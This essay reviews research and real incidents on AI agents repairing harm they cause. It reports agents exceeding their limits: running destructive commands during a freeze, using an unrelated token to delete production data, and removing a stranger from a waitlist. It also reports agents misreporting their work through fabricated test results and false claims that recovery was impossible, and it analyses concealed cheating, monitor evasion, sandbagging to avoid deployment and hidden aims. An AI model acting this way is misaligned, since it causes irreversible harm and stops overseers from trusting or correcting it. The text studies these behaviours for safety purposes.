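An agent that is willing and able to repair an error still has to choose how. The best choice depends partly on what people care about, so researchers have begun to ask them. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare ways for an agent to repair harm it had caused on a computer.

### Four repairs for one infection

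In their main example, an agent downloads a routine software update from the vendor's official server. Attackers have taken over the server and signed the update with a stolen certificate. Once the agent installs it, the computer joins a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that flood other people's servers with traffic. The agent has several reasonable options.

| Repair | Main advantage | Main drawback |
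|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the network and stop the malicious program | Ends the attack almost at once | Leaves the malicious files in place and the user offline |
| Roll back the update, delete what it added and scan for viruses | Keeps the user's own files and settings | The scan may miss something |
| Restore the whole system from a trusted backup | Removes hidden changes made since the backup | Also removes the user's work since the backup |
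| Wipe the disk, reinstall everything, change all passwords and check the other computers on the network | Leaves the least to chance | Slow and disruptive |

None of these repairs does anything for the people whose servers the computer has already attacked.

Li and colleagues call the problem of choosing between such repairs harm recovery. They describe a repair as a path τ, a sequence of actions and computer states that starts in a harmful state and ends in a final state s_T. A function R scores each path by how well it matches human preferences. The agent should follow the policy π with the highest expected score among those that end in a safe state:

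π* = arg max E[R(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe

S_safe is the set of states in which the system is stable and the harm is gone or as small as possible. Because R scores the whole path, two repairs that end in the same state can get different scores, for example if one keeps the user offline for a day. The formula doesn't require the agent to restore an earlier state or to approximate what would have happened without the error. Whether the agent should do either depends on people's preferences.

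The agent still needs a way to identify harmful states. Li and colleagues assume a detector that always identifies them correctly, so their work doesn't address this step, where many agents in *SecondChance* may have failed.

### Fast and narrow

To learn what people prefer, Li and colleagues had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, from financial loss to psychological distress. The model also wrote several repair plans for each scenario. In a first study, 20 annotators with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices, imagining that the harm had happened to them. Li and colleagues identified eight qualities of repair plans from these explanations. In a second study, 230 annotators rated plans on each quality from 1 to 5 and picked the plan they would want the agent to carry out. This produced 1,130 compared pairs.

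The table shows how a one-point higher rating on each quality changed the odds that annotators would choose a plan, with the other seven ratings held constant. The percentages are calculated from the coefficients in Li and colleagues' regression.

| Quality | What a high rating means | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The agent can finish the plan quickly | +29% |
| Focus | The plan targets the core problem without overreach | +28% |
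| Side harms | The plan avoids causing new harm | +9% (not significant) |
| Communication | The plan keeps affected people informed | +9% (not significant) |
| Autonomy | The plan respects users' choices and consults them | +6% (not significant) |
| Likelihood of success | The plan will probably work | −2% (not significant) |
| Long-term resolution | The plan prevents a recurrence | −8% (not significant) |
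| Comprehensiveness | The plan deals with every aspect of the harm | −27% |

Suppose two plans are the same except that the first scores one point higher on speed and focus and one point lower on comprehensiveness. By these figures, people would choose the first about 70 per cent of the time.

This doesn't mean people want an agent to leave some of the harm in place. A thorough plan usually also does more to prevent a recurrence and to inform people, and the regression counts those benefits under other qualities, so comprehensiveness may mostly measure extra length and complexity. Oddly, likelihood of success made no detectable difference, though few people would choose a repair they expected to fail. The ratings may have been too noisy to show smaller effects.

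An agent that learned from these choices might still repair too little. In the botnet example, stopping the malicious program looks fast and focused, but attackers who have copied the user's passwords can come back. A person comparing two written plans may not think of this, and a real user may not find out until much later.

### How context changes the weights

Li and colleagues sorted the scenarios into ten topics by their wording and estimated how much each quality mattered in each topic. Focus mattered most in scenarios about managing cloud computing's energy use, and likelihood of success mattered most in those about responsible AI platforms. Speed mattered most when an agent was directing city traffic. People gave more weight than usual to autonomy and communication in scenarios about mental health support. Communication mattered most when an agent controlled access to a system, and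 less than usual in scenarios about social media. The weight of comprehensiveness and side harms did not reliably change with the topic.

The differences between topics are more informative than the size of any one estimate. Each scenario's topic weights add up to one, so the model cannot cleanly separate a quality's general importance from its importance across the ten topics.

### When people disagree

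Two annotators independently judged 130 of the pairs, and they often disagreed. Li and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 means the annotators agreed only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agreed. If chance agreement was about one half, they agreed on roughly 75 of the 130 pairs, compared with 65 by chance, which is a small enough difference that it could be luck.

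Li and colleagues conclude from the annotators' disagreement that people weigh speed, thoroughness and consultation differently when judging a repair, so there is often no single correct answer. Their method also made disagreement likely, because they instructed the language model to write scenarios with no single best solution. Some annotators may also have read the long descriptions carelessly. Showing people the same pair twice would help separate these explanations. If they make the same choice both times but still disagree with each other, the disagreement probably reflects their values.

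If it does, "put it right" will often mean different things to different principals, even when they agree that something went wrong. An agent that follows the average preference will then choose the wrong repair for many of the people it serves. Li and colleagues suggest tailoring repairs to each person's tolerance for risk, but an agent can also ask people what they want. In the botnet example, it could first disconnect the computer from the network to contain the damage, then let the user choose between a rollback, a backup and a full reinstallation.

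### Choosing repairs by learned preferences

Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a benchmark of 50 repair tasks on a simulated desktop. The tasks cover 25 harmful situations, each in two versions, one with a limit of 15 steps and one with a limit of 50. In one situation, an agent has shared a file of sensitive employee data in a company's general chat channel instead of the accountants' private channel. In their example repair, the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can still open the file, shares it again in the right channel and explains the error.

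They compared three systems, all of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to operate the computer:

- The base agent starts work on the repair directly.
- The rubric-based agent first writes ten plans. GPT-4.1 compares them in pairs on the eight qualities, and the agent follows the winner.
- The reward-model agent also writes ten plans, but a small model trained on the 1,130 human choices scores them.

Thirty annotators watched pairs of videos of the resulting repairs and chose the better one. Li and colleagues converted these choices into Elo points, a chess rating scale on which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning. The reward-model agent scored 120 points above the base agent and 45 above the rubric-based agent, so people would prefer its repairs to the base agent's about 67 per cent of the time and to the rubric-based agent's about 56 per cent of the time.

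The agent trained on people's choices had a statistically significant lead over the base agent, but its lead over the rubric-based agent was within the margin of error. An automated judge preferred the rubric-based agent about 60 per cent of the time. The results therefore don't show that training on people's choices works better than giving a model a written list of what people value.

Part of the lead over the base agent may come from having any plan at all, rather than from preferences. The base agent received no written plan, and Li and colleagues did not test an agent that followed a plan picked at random from the ten. Both planning agents had their clearest advantage in the 15-step tasks, where any sensible plan might help an agent avoid wasting steps.

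BackBench also gives little evidence about disclosure and consultation, because the planning instructions stated that the agent could not email the user or anyone else affected. It does not independently confirm that people prefer fast repairs, since the annotators had instructions to choose the faster agent when two achieved the same result.

### Being asked first

In Li and colleagues' survey, consulting the user made no significant difference overall, but *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) suggests that it matters a great deal for some actions. In that study, 20 computer science students carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a working agent that can edit files and send messages. One task was to write and send an email to a professor, using a test account. The agent sent the email without showing a preview.

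All 20 students objected that the agent had not checked with them before sending the email, although most thought the email was adequate or good. They rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for the email and 2.40 for checking an assignment before submission, although the researchers had classed the assignment task as having the highest stakes. One student had told the agent to send the email and still expected it to stop for a final review. Even a harmless action could concern students if the agent did not mention it. In a planning task, eight students were surprised to find that it had saved a schedule to their folder.

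Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to approve actions that they cannot undo and that other people will see. They acknowledge that the email task differed from the others in several ways, so the study cannot show which difference mattered. The tasks didn't involve repairs, but a repair often requires the same kind of action, such as telling customers that an earlier message was wrong. An agent that sends such a correction without asking may upset its principal a second time.

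People also seem to like checking work in stages. In an experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate steps, while seven preferred a single check at the end. Early checks saved the most time when the agent made its mistake early. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants valued being able to edit one faulty step, because with an ordinary agent they had to rewrite the whole request and run it again. This is consistent with the preference for focused repairs in Li and colleagues' survey.

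### Apologies and self-correction

An agent that tells someone about an error also has to decide how to word it. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected it. The correction was always the same, but the apology could be a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the cause or an expression of sympathy.

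People preferred explanations overall, especially when the chatbot had given a confusing time for a restaurant reservation. When it had suggested careers based on gender stereotypes, they preferred sympathy, and some thought blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. They had no clear preference when it had invented a citation, where an apology may matter less than whether the replacement citation exists.

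Who makes the correction also affects trust. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Then a web page, a second chatbot presented as an expert, or Drew itself corrected the claim. All three corrected people's beliefs about equally well. But on a seven-point scale, people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the web page's.

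This could encourage developers to build agents that disclose their errors, since agents can do so without losing their users' trust. However, Drew made the same kinds of mistake in every group, and the researchers had scripted Drew's correction. Users may therefore trust an agent more for correcting one error even if it misses many others.

An apology without a repair is weak evidence of how an agent will behave later. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing against each other, an apology was a poor predictor of whether the agent would go on to cooperate. An attempted repair, even an imperfect one, may build more trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of robot failures, cites an earlier finding that people trusted a robot more when it tried to repair a fault than when it did nothing. But that trust could be misplaced if the attempt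 makes the damage worse, as some attempted repairs in *SecondChance* may have done.

### Imagined and real failures

Li and colleagues' annotators had not suffered the harms they read about. They all lived in the United States and had degrees and programming skills, so they also may not represent the customers or patients whom an agent's error would affect. Asking people to imagine being harmed does not fully solve this problem.

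In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Kim and colleagues showed 73 regular users of AI agents short descriptions of failures, such as an agent taking a drastic step without asking or reporting work it had not done. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. They were also more willing to keep delegating work. Scenario surveys may therefore exaggerate how serious people will find an error, and perhaps how urgently they will want it repaired. But the real failures may also have been milder than the imagined ones.

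People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting what the agent was allowed to do as a remedy, while those who had experienced one more often suggested clearer instructions or checking its work by hand. One participant, whose agent had made changes beyond the task, inspected them all, discarded them and redid the job personally. The participant still called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to use the agent for such work again. Mittal and colleagues note that such ratings do not reflect how much work the repair took.

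## What incident records show about failed repairs

When a deployed agent does serious damage, its user or a journalist may report it publicly, and AI incident databases collect these reports. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents by what had gone wrong between an agent and the people around it. One category covers incidents in which nobody could repair the damage.

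### Forty-two incidents without an effective repair

Wang and colleagues searched two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the repositories' own "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked the news reports behind each one and dropped 255 that involved no deployed agent, caused no actual harm, or did not concern how people and the agent interacted. They also checked 280 of the records that the search had not returned and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, a quarter of those that qualified.

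Two of the researchers then labeled each incident with one or more of twelve kinds of failure and with the agent's level of autonomy. Autonomy is low when the user takes part at every step, as in a chat, and high when the agent takes the lead and the user only delegates, approves or watches. Both researchers labeled the same fifth of the incidents separately and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.95 for autonomy and at least 0.74 for each kind of failure.

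The category "no effective repair" applies when the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or get a meaningful remedy. It covers 42 incidents, 22 at low autonomy and 20 at high. In the low-autonomy cases, people usually wanted to correct something the system had written. For example, Microsoft's Copilot falsely said a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on. The false statements disappeared for three days and then came back.

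In the high-autonomy cases, people had to undo something the agent had done. Wang and colleagues report that in some cases the agent had destroyed the means of recovery. In others, the harm fell on an outsider who had no dealings with the agent or its user, and the agent could not reverse it. They conclude that people can undo an action only if it leaves intact what they need to undo it. Designers therefore have to secure reversibility beforehand, through what they permit the agent to do, rather than by adding an undo button later.

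The 42 incidents make up 6 per cent of the collection, but this is not the rate at which repairs fail, because successful repairs seldom become public. They are 8 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and 5 per cent of the low-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences, partly because the high-autonomy incidents come mostly from recent years and more capable systems.

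Neither repository has a field for whether anyone could undo the outcome, so the details have to come from accounts of individual cases.

### Replit's rollback

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, an online development platform. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, but it ran destructive commands on the live database. By SaaStr's count, it deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It also reportedly produced fake data and made up test results.

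When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked", according to his screenshots, which SFist (2025) reported on. It also told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Vanlightly writes in a blog post that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

The agent was therefore wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and Lemkin seems to have believed it at first. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

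Two accounts differ on who carried out the repair, but neither credits the agent. Vanlightly credits Lemkin, while a press article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both may be right, since Lemkin would have used a tool that Replit had built.

The rollback also discarded every change made since the chosen checkpoint, including the agent's record of the conversation. A user who had kept no screenshots would have recovered the database but lost much of the evidence of what the agent had done and claimed.

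Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback. Replit's current documentation page *Data recovery* gives a recovery method for each kind of database. Production databases on the Core plan have seven days of history. If an agent on that plan hid a deletion for eight days, the user could no longer use that history to reverse it.

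### PocketOS and the backups that seemed lost

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. An agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. It found and used an access token that was meant for managing internet domains but also allowed deletions in production. With one command to Railway, which hosted the data, it deleted both the database and the backups stored alongside it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said this took nine seconds.

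Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The belief that the data was gone for good came from Railway's first replies rather than from the confession. Those replies indicated that Railway could not recover the database or any backup. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, in Tom's Hardware, reported the loss of months of customer data.

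Railway had recovered the deleted data by 27 April. Tom's Hardware's follow-up, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), described it as restored "apparently in full". The data may have come from the off-site copies Railway keeps in case of a fire or hardware failure. The rental firms still lost working time, as the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively stopped business for some of them.

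According to Railway, a customer who deleted a database through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same instruction through the API, the interface for software, deleted the database immediately and permanently. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. It also promised to change its display of backups, which had made available backups look unavailable.

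The case supports Wang and colleagues' point that whether an action can be undone depends on earlier design decisions. It also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell what an action has left intact. Their discussion still cites the deleted PocketOS backups as an example of a lost means of reversal, although Railway had restored the data months earlier. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss". Databases often record an incident while it is news, and a recovery three days later gets less attention. Some other incidents in these collections may also have ended better than their records suggest.

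### Antigravity and the erased drive

In late 2025, a user who gave his name as Tassos M asked Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent, to clear a project's cache of temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran a command that deleted everything on his D: drive instead of one folder. The command included an option that skips the usual confirmation request, and files deleted this way do not go to the recycle bin. He blamed Turbo mode, a setting in which the agent runs commands without asking for approval.

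The agent told the user, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that," and called itself "deeply, deeply sorry". It then suggested recovery software and, according to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*, "possibly hiring a professional". This was sensible advice, because a deleted file's contents usually stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and software can sometimes recover them. The user tried Recuva, a popular recovery program, but it could not salvage most of his photos, videos and other media.

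Here the loss seems to have been permanent, as first reported. No hosting company had a spare copy, so the repair depended on the user alone. The agent was right that recovery was worth trying, but its advice was of little use without a backup.

Another user reported in a post titled *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's developer forum that Antigravity had wiped a whole C: drive on 21 July 2026, with "total and irreversible loss". This is one person's account from soon after the event, like Crane's when he believed his backups were gone.

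### The lost place on a waitlist

In the fourth case, the agent harmed a stranger. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Andrew Bird describes setting up an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular gym classes in Melbourne. The agent discovered that the booking system let it reserve classes months early and cancel other members' places. According to the magazine Information Age, when Bird asked whether it could also move him up a waitlist, the agent replied that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" and that the removal had gone through, so Bird had moved from fourth place to third.

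Bird asked the agent to reverse the removal. "Bad news – I can't add them back," it answered, and explained which permissions prevented this. The software company Conduction describes the flaw as one-way, because the system checked permissions when someone joined a list but not when someone cancelled, so the agent could remove a stranger but not re-enrol them.

If so, its answer was correct, but it covered only what the agent itself could do. Staff at the gym could presumably have put the member back until the class took place. None of the published accounts mentions anyone asking them to, or telling the member what had happened. Bird notes that he had to tell the agent to email the software provider about the flaw and suggest fixes. That email may have protected other members from the same problem, but it did not repair the harm to the member who had lost a place.

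The records differ on why the agent removed the member. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* describes the removal as a test of what the agent could do. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), another AI-generated summary, gives the purpose as moving the agent's owner up the list. The agent's own message fits either reading. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), describes the removal as an unintended way of doing what the user had asked. It links the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that technically meets its objective but conflicts with the user's intention.

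Almost everything known about the case comes from Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products. Information Age reports considerable public scepticism for that reason. Bird's article doesn't mention the request to undo the removal, which became public through a later ABC News interview.

### Admitting fault and helping with the repair

| Incident | What the agent told the user | Who attempted the repair | What came back |
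|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | It had panicked, and a rollback was impossible | Lemkin or Replit | The data |
| PocketOS | It had broken a list of safety rules | Railway | The data, apparently in full |
| Antigravity | It had no permission, and recovery software might help | The user | A minority of the media files at most |
| Gym waitlist | It could not add the member back | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing, as far as is known |

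All four agents admitted what they had done, and none of them restored anything, a gap that also appeared in *SecondChance*.

The agents in the Replit and PocketOS incidents confessed only after the user had found the damage and asked about it, and Antigravity's confession also reads like the answer to a question. The users learned little new from these confessions. The gym agent reported the removal in its next message, before Bird could have noticed it, but presented it as progress. That message was still the most useful of the four disclosures, because it reached Bird while the member's place might still have been worth restoring.

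After a deletion, the owner needs to know which command the agent ran, when it ran it, whose access it used and which copies might survive. An agent can report the first three from its own history. It often can't know the fourth, because a hosting company may hold the copies, or only the user may be able to access them. At PocketOS, the agent could accurately have said, "I can't restore this, but Railway might have a copy." Replit's agent could have said something similar, but it told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, when at most it knew that it couldn't do so itself. A frank confession may make such a mistake more dangerous if the user trusts the agent's other claims because it admitted fault.

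Antigravity's agent came closest to helping, because it proposed a next step. The two successful recoveries depended on a rollback feature and a hosting company's copies, both outside the agent. Lemkin and Crane would have had the same chance of recovery if their agents had said nothing, provided they noticed the loss in time.

### Whether any agent resisted

None of the four cases shows an agent resisting a repair. At PocketOS and in the Antigravity case, a single command removed both the data and the nearest means of recovery before anyone had asked for a repair. The timing alone doesn't rule out resistance, since an agent that expected a reversal might destroy backups in advance, like the plain maximiser in the records example. But a mistake explains both cases better, because neither agent had an evident goal that the destruction would protect. Restoring PocketOS's production database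 would not have set back a task in the staging environment, and restoring a drive full of photos would hardly have interfered with clearing a cache.

Replit's agent is harder to judge. It produced fake data and falsely stated that recovery was impossible, as one would expect from an agent trying to keep its principal from ordering a repair, and SaaStr says it "attempted to conceal the action". One would also expect this from a language model that fills gaps with plausible text and never checks whether a rollback exists. The agent's remark that it had panicked does not help decide between these explanations, because a model can compose such a remark afterwards to suit the question. Whatever the cause, the false statement could have obstructed the repair if Lemkin had acted on it.

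The gym case is the only one of the four in which the repair would have undone something the user had wanted from the agent, because putting the member back would have returned Bird to fourth place. An agent protecting that result could have sent the same message as one that lacked permission. The one-way flaw makes inability the more likely explanation, but the agent itself supplied that explanation.

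Elsewhere in Wang and colleagues' collection, the closest thing to resistance is a set of 17 high-autonomy incidents in which people tried and failed to halt an agent or take over from it. In one, an agent began deleting the Gmail inbox of an alignment director at Meta, who used her phone to send it repeated commands to stop. The commands didn't stop it, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the program there, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The agent may have ignored her commands, or the software running it may not have acted on them until it was too late.

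Wang and colleagues coded only what the source reports could establish and did not infer intentions, so their categories would not distinguish a resisting agent from a broken one. Telling them apart would require logs that show the order of events. An agent that deletes a backup only after an engineer asks for it, or repeats its original change each time someone reverses it, would be much better evidence of resistance than any of these cases. Without such logs, both kinds of agent would probably appear in an incident database under "no effective repair".

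## Training agents to disclose and repair

Most of the agents in these incidents admitted fault only after someone had found the damage. Developers could reward agents for reporting damage sooner and helping to repair it. An agent has to earn more reward for honestly reporting an error than for staying silent, but not more for repairing an error than for working carefully.

### The price of an admitted error

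Suppose an agent in training scores 0 for a task it completes without errors. If it makes an error and discloses it, it loses *d*, but it earns *b* if it then repairs the error. If it conceals the error, the developers detect the concealment with probability *q*, in which case the agent loses *c*.

No error: 0

Error disclosed and repaired: b − d

Error concealed: −qc

Avoiding the error beats disclosing it if d − b is positive. Disclosing it beats concealing it if d − b is less than qc. The agent therefore has reason both to avoid errors and to disclose the ones it makes only if:

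0 < d − b < qc

With *c* at 10 and *q* at 0.3, the net cost of an admitted error has to lie between 0 and 3.

| Cost of disclosure, d | Repair bonus, b | Net cost | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Avoiding errors, and disclosing any that happen |
| 5 | 6 | −1 | Causing errors in order to repair them |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | Avoiding errors, but concealing any that happen |

If the detection probability *q* falls to 0.1, the upper limit drops to 1, and the agent in the first row starts to conceal its errors. The developers could bring the limit back to 3 by raising *c* to 30, but that also gives the agent more to gain from evading detection. Cutting *q* from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the agent's expected penalty by 2 when *c* is 10 and by 6 when *c* is 30. If nobody ever detects concealed errors, no penalty, however large, will deter concealment.

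The lower limit can rise too, because careful work takes effort. If a careless shortcut saves the agent 2, the net loss from an admitted error has to exceed 2, which leaves a range of 2 to 3. That range disappears once *q* falls below 0.2.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) analysed a similar choice with a model from evolutionary biology. Some of the agent's tasks have no honest solution. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly or report that it cannot do the task. Successful cheating earns a reward of 1, and a penalty cancels this reward if a monitor detects the cheating. Covert cheating then has a higher expected payoff than open cheating if the payoff lost by hiding is smaller than the resulting drop in the probability of detection.

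On an unsolvable task, honest work earns no reward, so the monitor has to catch nearly all covert cheating to remove the incentive to cheat. If cheating and hiding it together lower the agent's payoff by 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 95 per cent of it.

Developers can also pay for honest reports. Suppose a report that a task is unsolvable earns *r*, and the developers check a share *s* of reports and pay nothing for false ones. To an agent that thinks the task is unsolvable with probability *w*, a report is worth:

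r[1 − s(1 − w)]

With *r* at 1 and *s* at 0.2, a report is worth 1 to an agent that is sure the task is unsolvable and 0.8 to an agent that knows it could have solved the task. If an honest solution would take the second agent more than 0.2 in effort, it is better off reporting a failure that never happened. A repair bonus that is too large creates the same problem.

The timing of the reward for reports also matters. In Hochberg's simulations of a neural network, reporting often failed to replace covert cheating when this reward was introduced at the same time as the penalty. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs.

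Real training does not always follow the pessimistic prediction. Hochberg reanalysed runs from published experiments that reduced coding models' reward when a detector judged them deceptive. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 runs produced models that did much better on the test they could see than on the full set of tests. With the strongest penalty, 13 of 90 runs did. A penalty can evidently reduce a problem as well as hide it, though this gap in test results doesn't prove that a model cheated deliberately.

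*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it cannot support. Its experiments cover only small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics.

### Confessions

One way around the inequality is to reward honesty separately from the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can, on request, write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that confesses to cheating still keeps that reward.

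Disclosing a violation does not reduce the agent's reward. In principle, it also earns no more than honestly reporting an answer with no violation, so the confession reward neither discourages nor encourages errors. The reward for the main answer still has to discourage them. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

The researchers tested the model on kinds of misbehaviour that its confession training had not covered, including cheating on tests, scheming and making up facts. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. As worded, this figure is a share of all responses, not just of those that broke an instruction, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model broke instructions in a fifth of its responses, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of those violations.

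Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model would not cheat on the confession too. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader earns more reward by cheating. Even if it can also fool the judge of its confession half the time, it earns more reward by confessing honestly if the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time. This is likely, because the model can point to exactly what it did.

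An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label its sentences with the required number, for example writing "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words. The judge graded the answers less accurately as training went on. The same judge graded the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

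A miscounted sentence is easy to point out, but critics doubt that the argument holds for subtler misconduct. Suppose the judge would notice an unconfessed manipulation 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest account of it, and mark the model down, 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does better to hide the manipulation and confess something trivial. Developers could change this incentive by giving the judge more computing time and by heavily punishing tampering that the model leaves out of its confession.

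Most missed confessions happened because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. This seriously limits repair, since the agent that turned on roaming for the wrong phone line had no sign that anything was wrong. Barak and colleagues add that a confession with a fixed structure may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. They also found one kind of test on which confessions seemed to get worse with training. The model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't disclose that it had done so because a high score would have kept it from being deployed.

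Confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an adapter to report honestly. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that operators switch on only for the report, so training it cannot alter how the model does its tasks. Training can also make models disclose less. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave models hidden behaviours such as flattery and then trained them to resist questioning. The models admitted those behaviours less often, even in response to new questions.

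### Admitting errors under questioning

A much simpler method had a surprisingly wide effect. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They trained GPT-4.1 to give one answer or the other, and then to reply honestly when the user asked whether that answer was true. The 770 training examples involved no tools, long tasks or secrets.

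They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden aim and told it to keep the aim confidential. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors and secretly use only American Airlines, although this cost far more. Untrained GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim. The trained model disclosed hidden aims with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of hidden aims that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. When questioned further, the model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

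Learning to admit one kind of error therefore carried over to admitting a very different kind of misconduct. But the model revealed its instructions whether or not it had managed to carry them out, and it pursued the hidden aims as often as before. The model may also have disclosed the aims partly because it had become less obedient to the system prompt, which told it to keep them secret. In a separate test with conflicting instructions, the trained model followed the system prompt 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. Li, Phuong and Tan think this contributed to the result but was unlikely to be the main cause.

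The effect depended on the model making the mistakes itself. When the training data supplied the wrong answers and taught the model only to admit them, questioning no longer drew out any details of the hidden aims. It also mattered whether the model believed what it was trained to say. On hard questions that it confidently got wrong, training it to say its answers were wrong mostly removed the effect, while training it to say they were correct, as it believed, restored much of the effect. Training an agent to confess errors it cannot see may therefore teach it to produce confessions rather than to report what it knows.

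### The same training, different honesty

A model that has learned to report its failures can lose the habit in later training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained models on a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. They took a small model that already admitted failed attempts and rewarded it only for correct solutions. They ran this training 20 times from the same starting model. The finished models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles and admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of their failures.

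Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, produced admission rates ranging from 19 to 85 per cent. A company could retrain an agent, see the same accuracy as before, and not notice that the agent had stopped reporting its failures. Smaller tests on two other families of models did not show the same spread.

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. In a larger model, this lowered the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.28 to 0.09. False claims of success fell from 27 to 14 per cent of failures, and silence fell from 21 to 2 per cent. The penalty also made the smaller model solve fewer puzzles.

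Rewarding admissions directly also worked, but only while the model still made some, because training cannot reinforce behavior that never occurs. This is another reason to reward disclosure from the start, as in Hochberg's simulations.

### Learning from recoveries

Disclosure is of limited use if nobody can mend the error, so other researchers have trained agents to recover from errors. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, ran agents on 20,000 desktop tasks. When an attempt succeeded, they had the agent resume from a point where it was likely to slip, to find new mistakes. If an attempt failed, they went back to the mistake and searched for a way to recover, using advice drawn from other attempts. They fine-tuned two models on 800,000 steps from these attempts, and a tenth of those steps showed an agent reconsidering what it had done.

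In their test, an agent takes over after a mistake and has to finish the task. When the mistake was five steps back, the larger of the two models succeeded in 33.2 per cent of cases, compared with 25.9 per cent for OpenCUA-32B, another open model of that size. It recognised the error in 59 per cent of cases, and OpenCUA-32B in 50 per cent.

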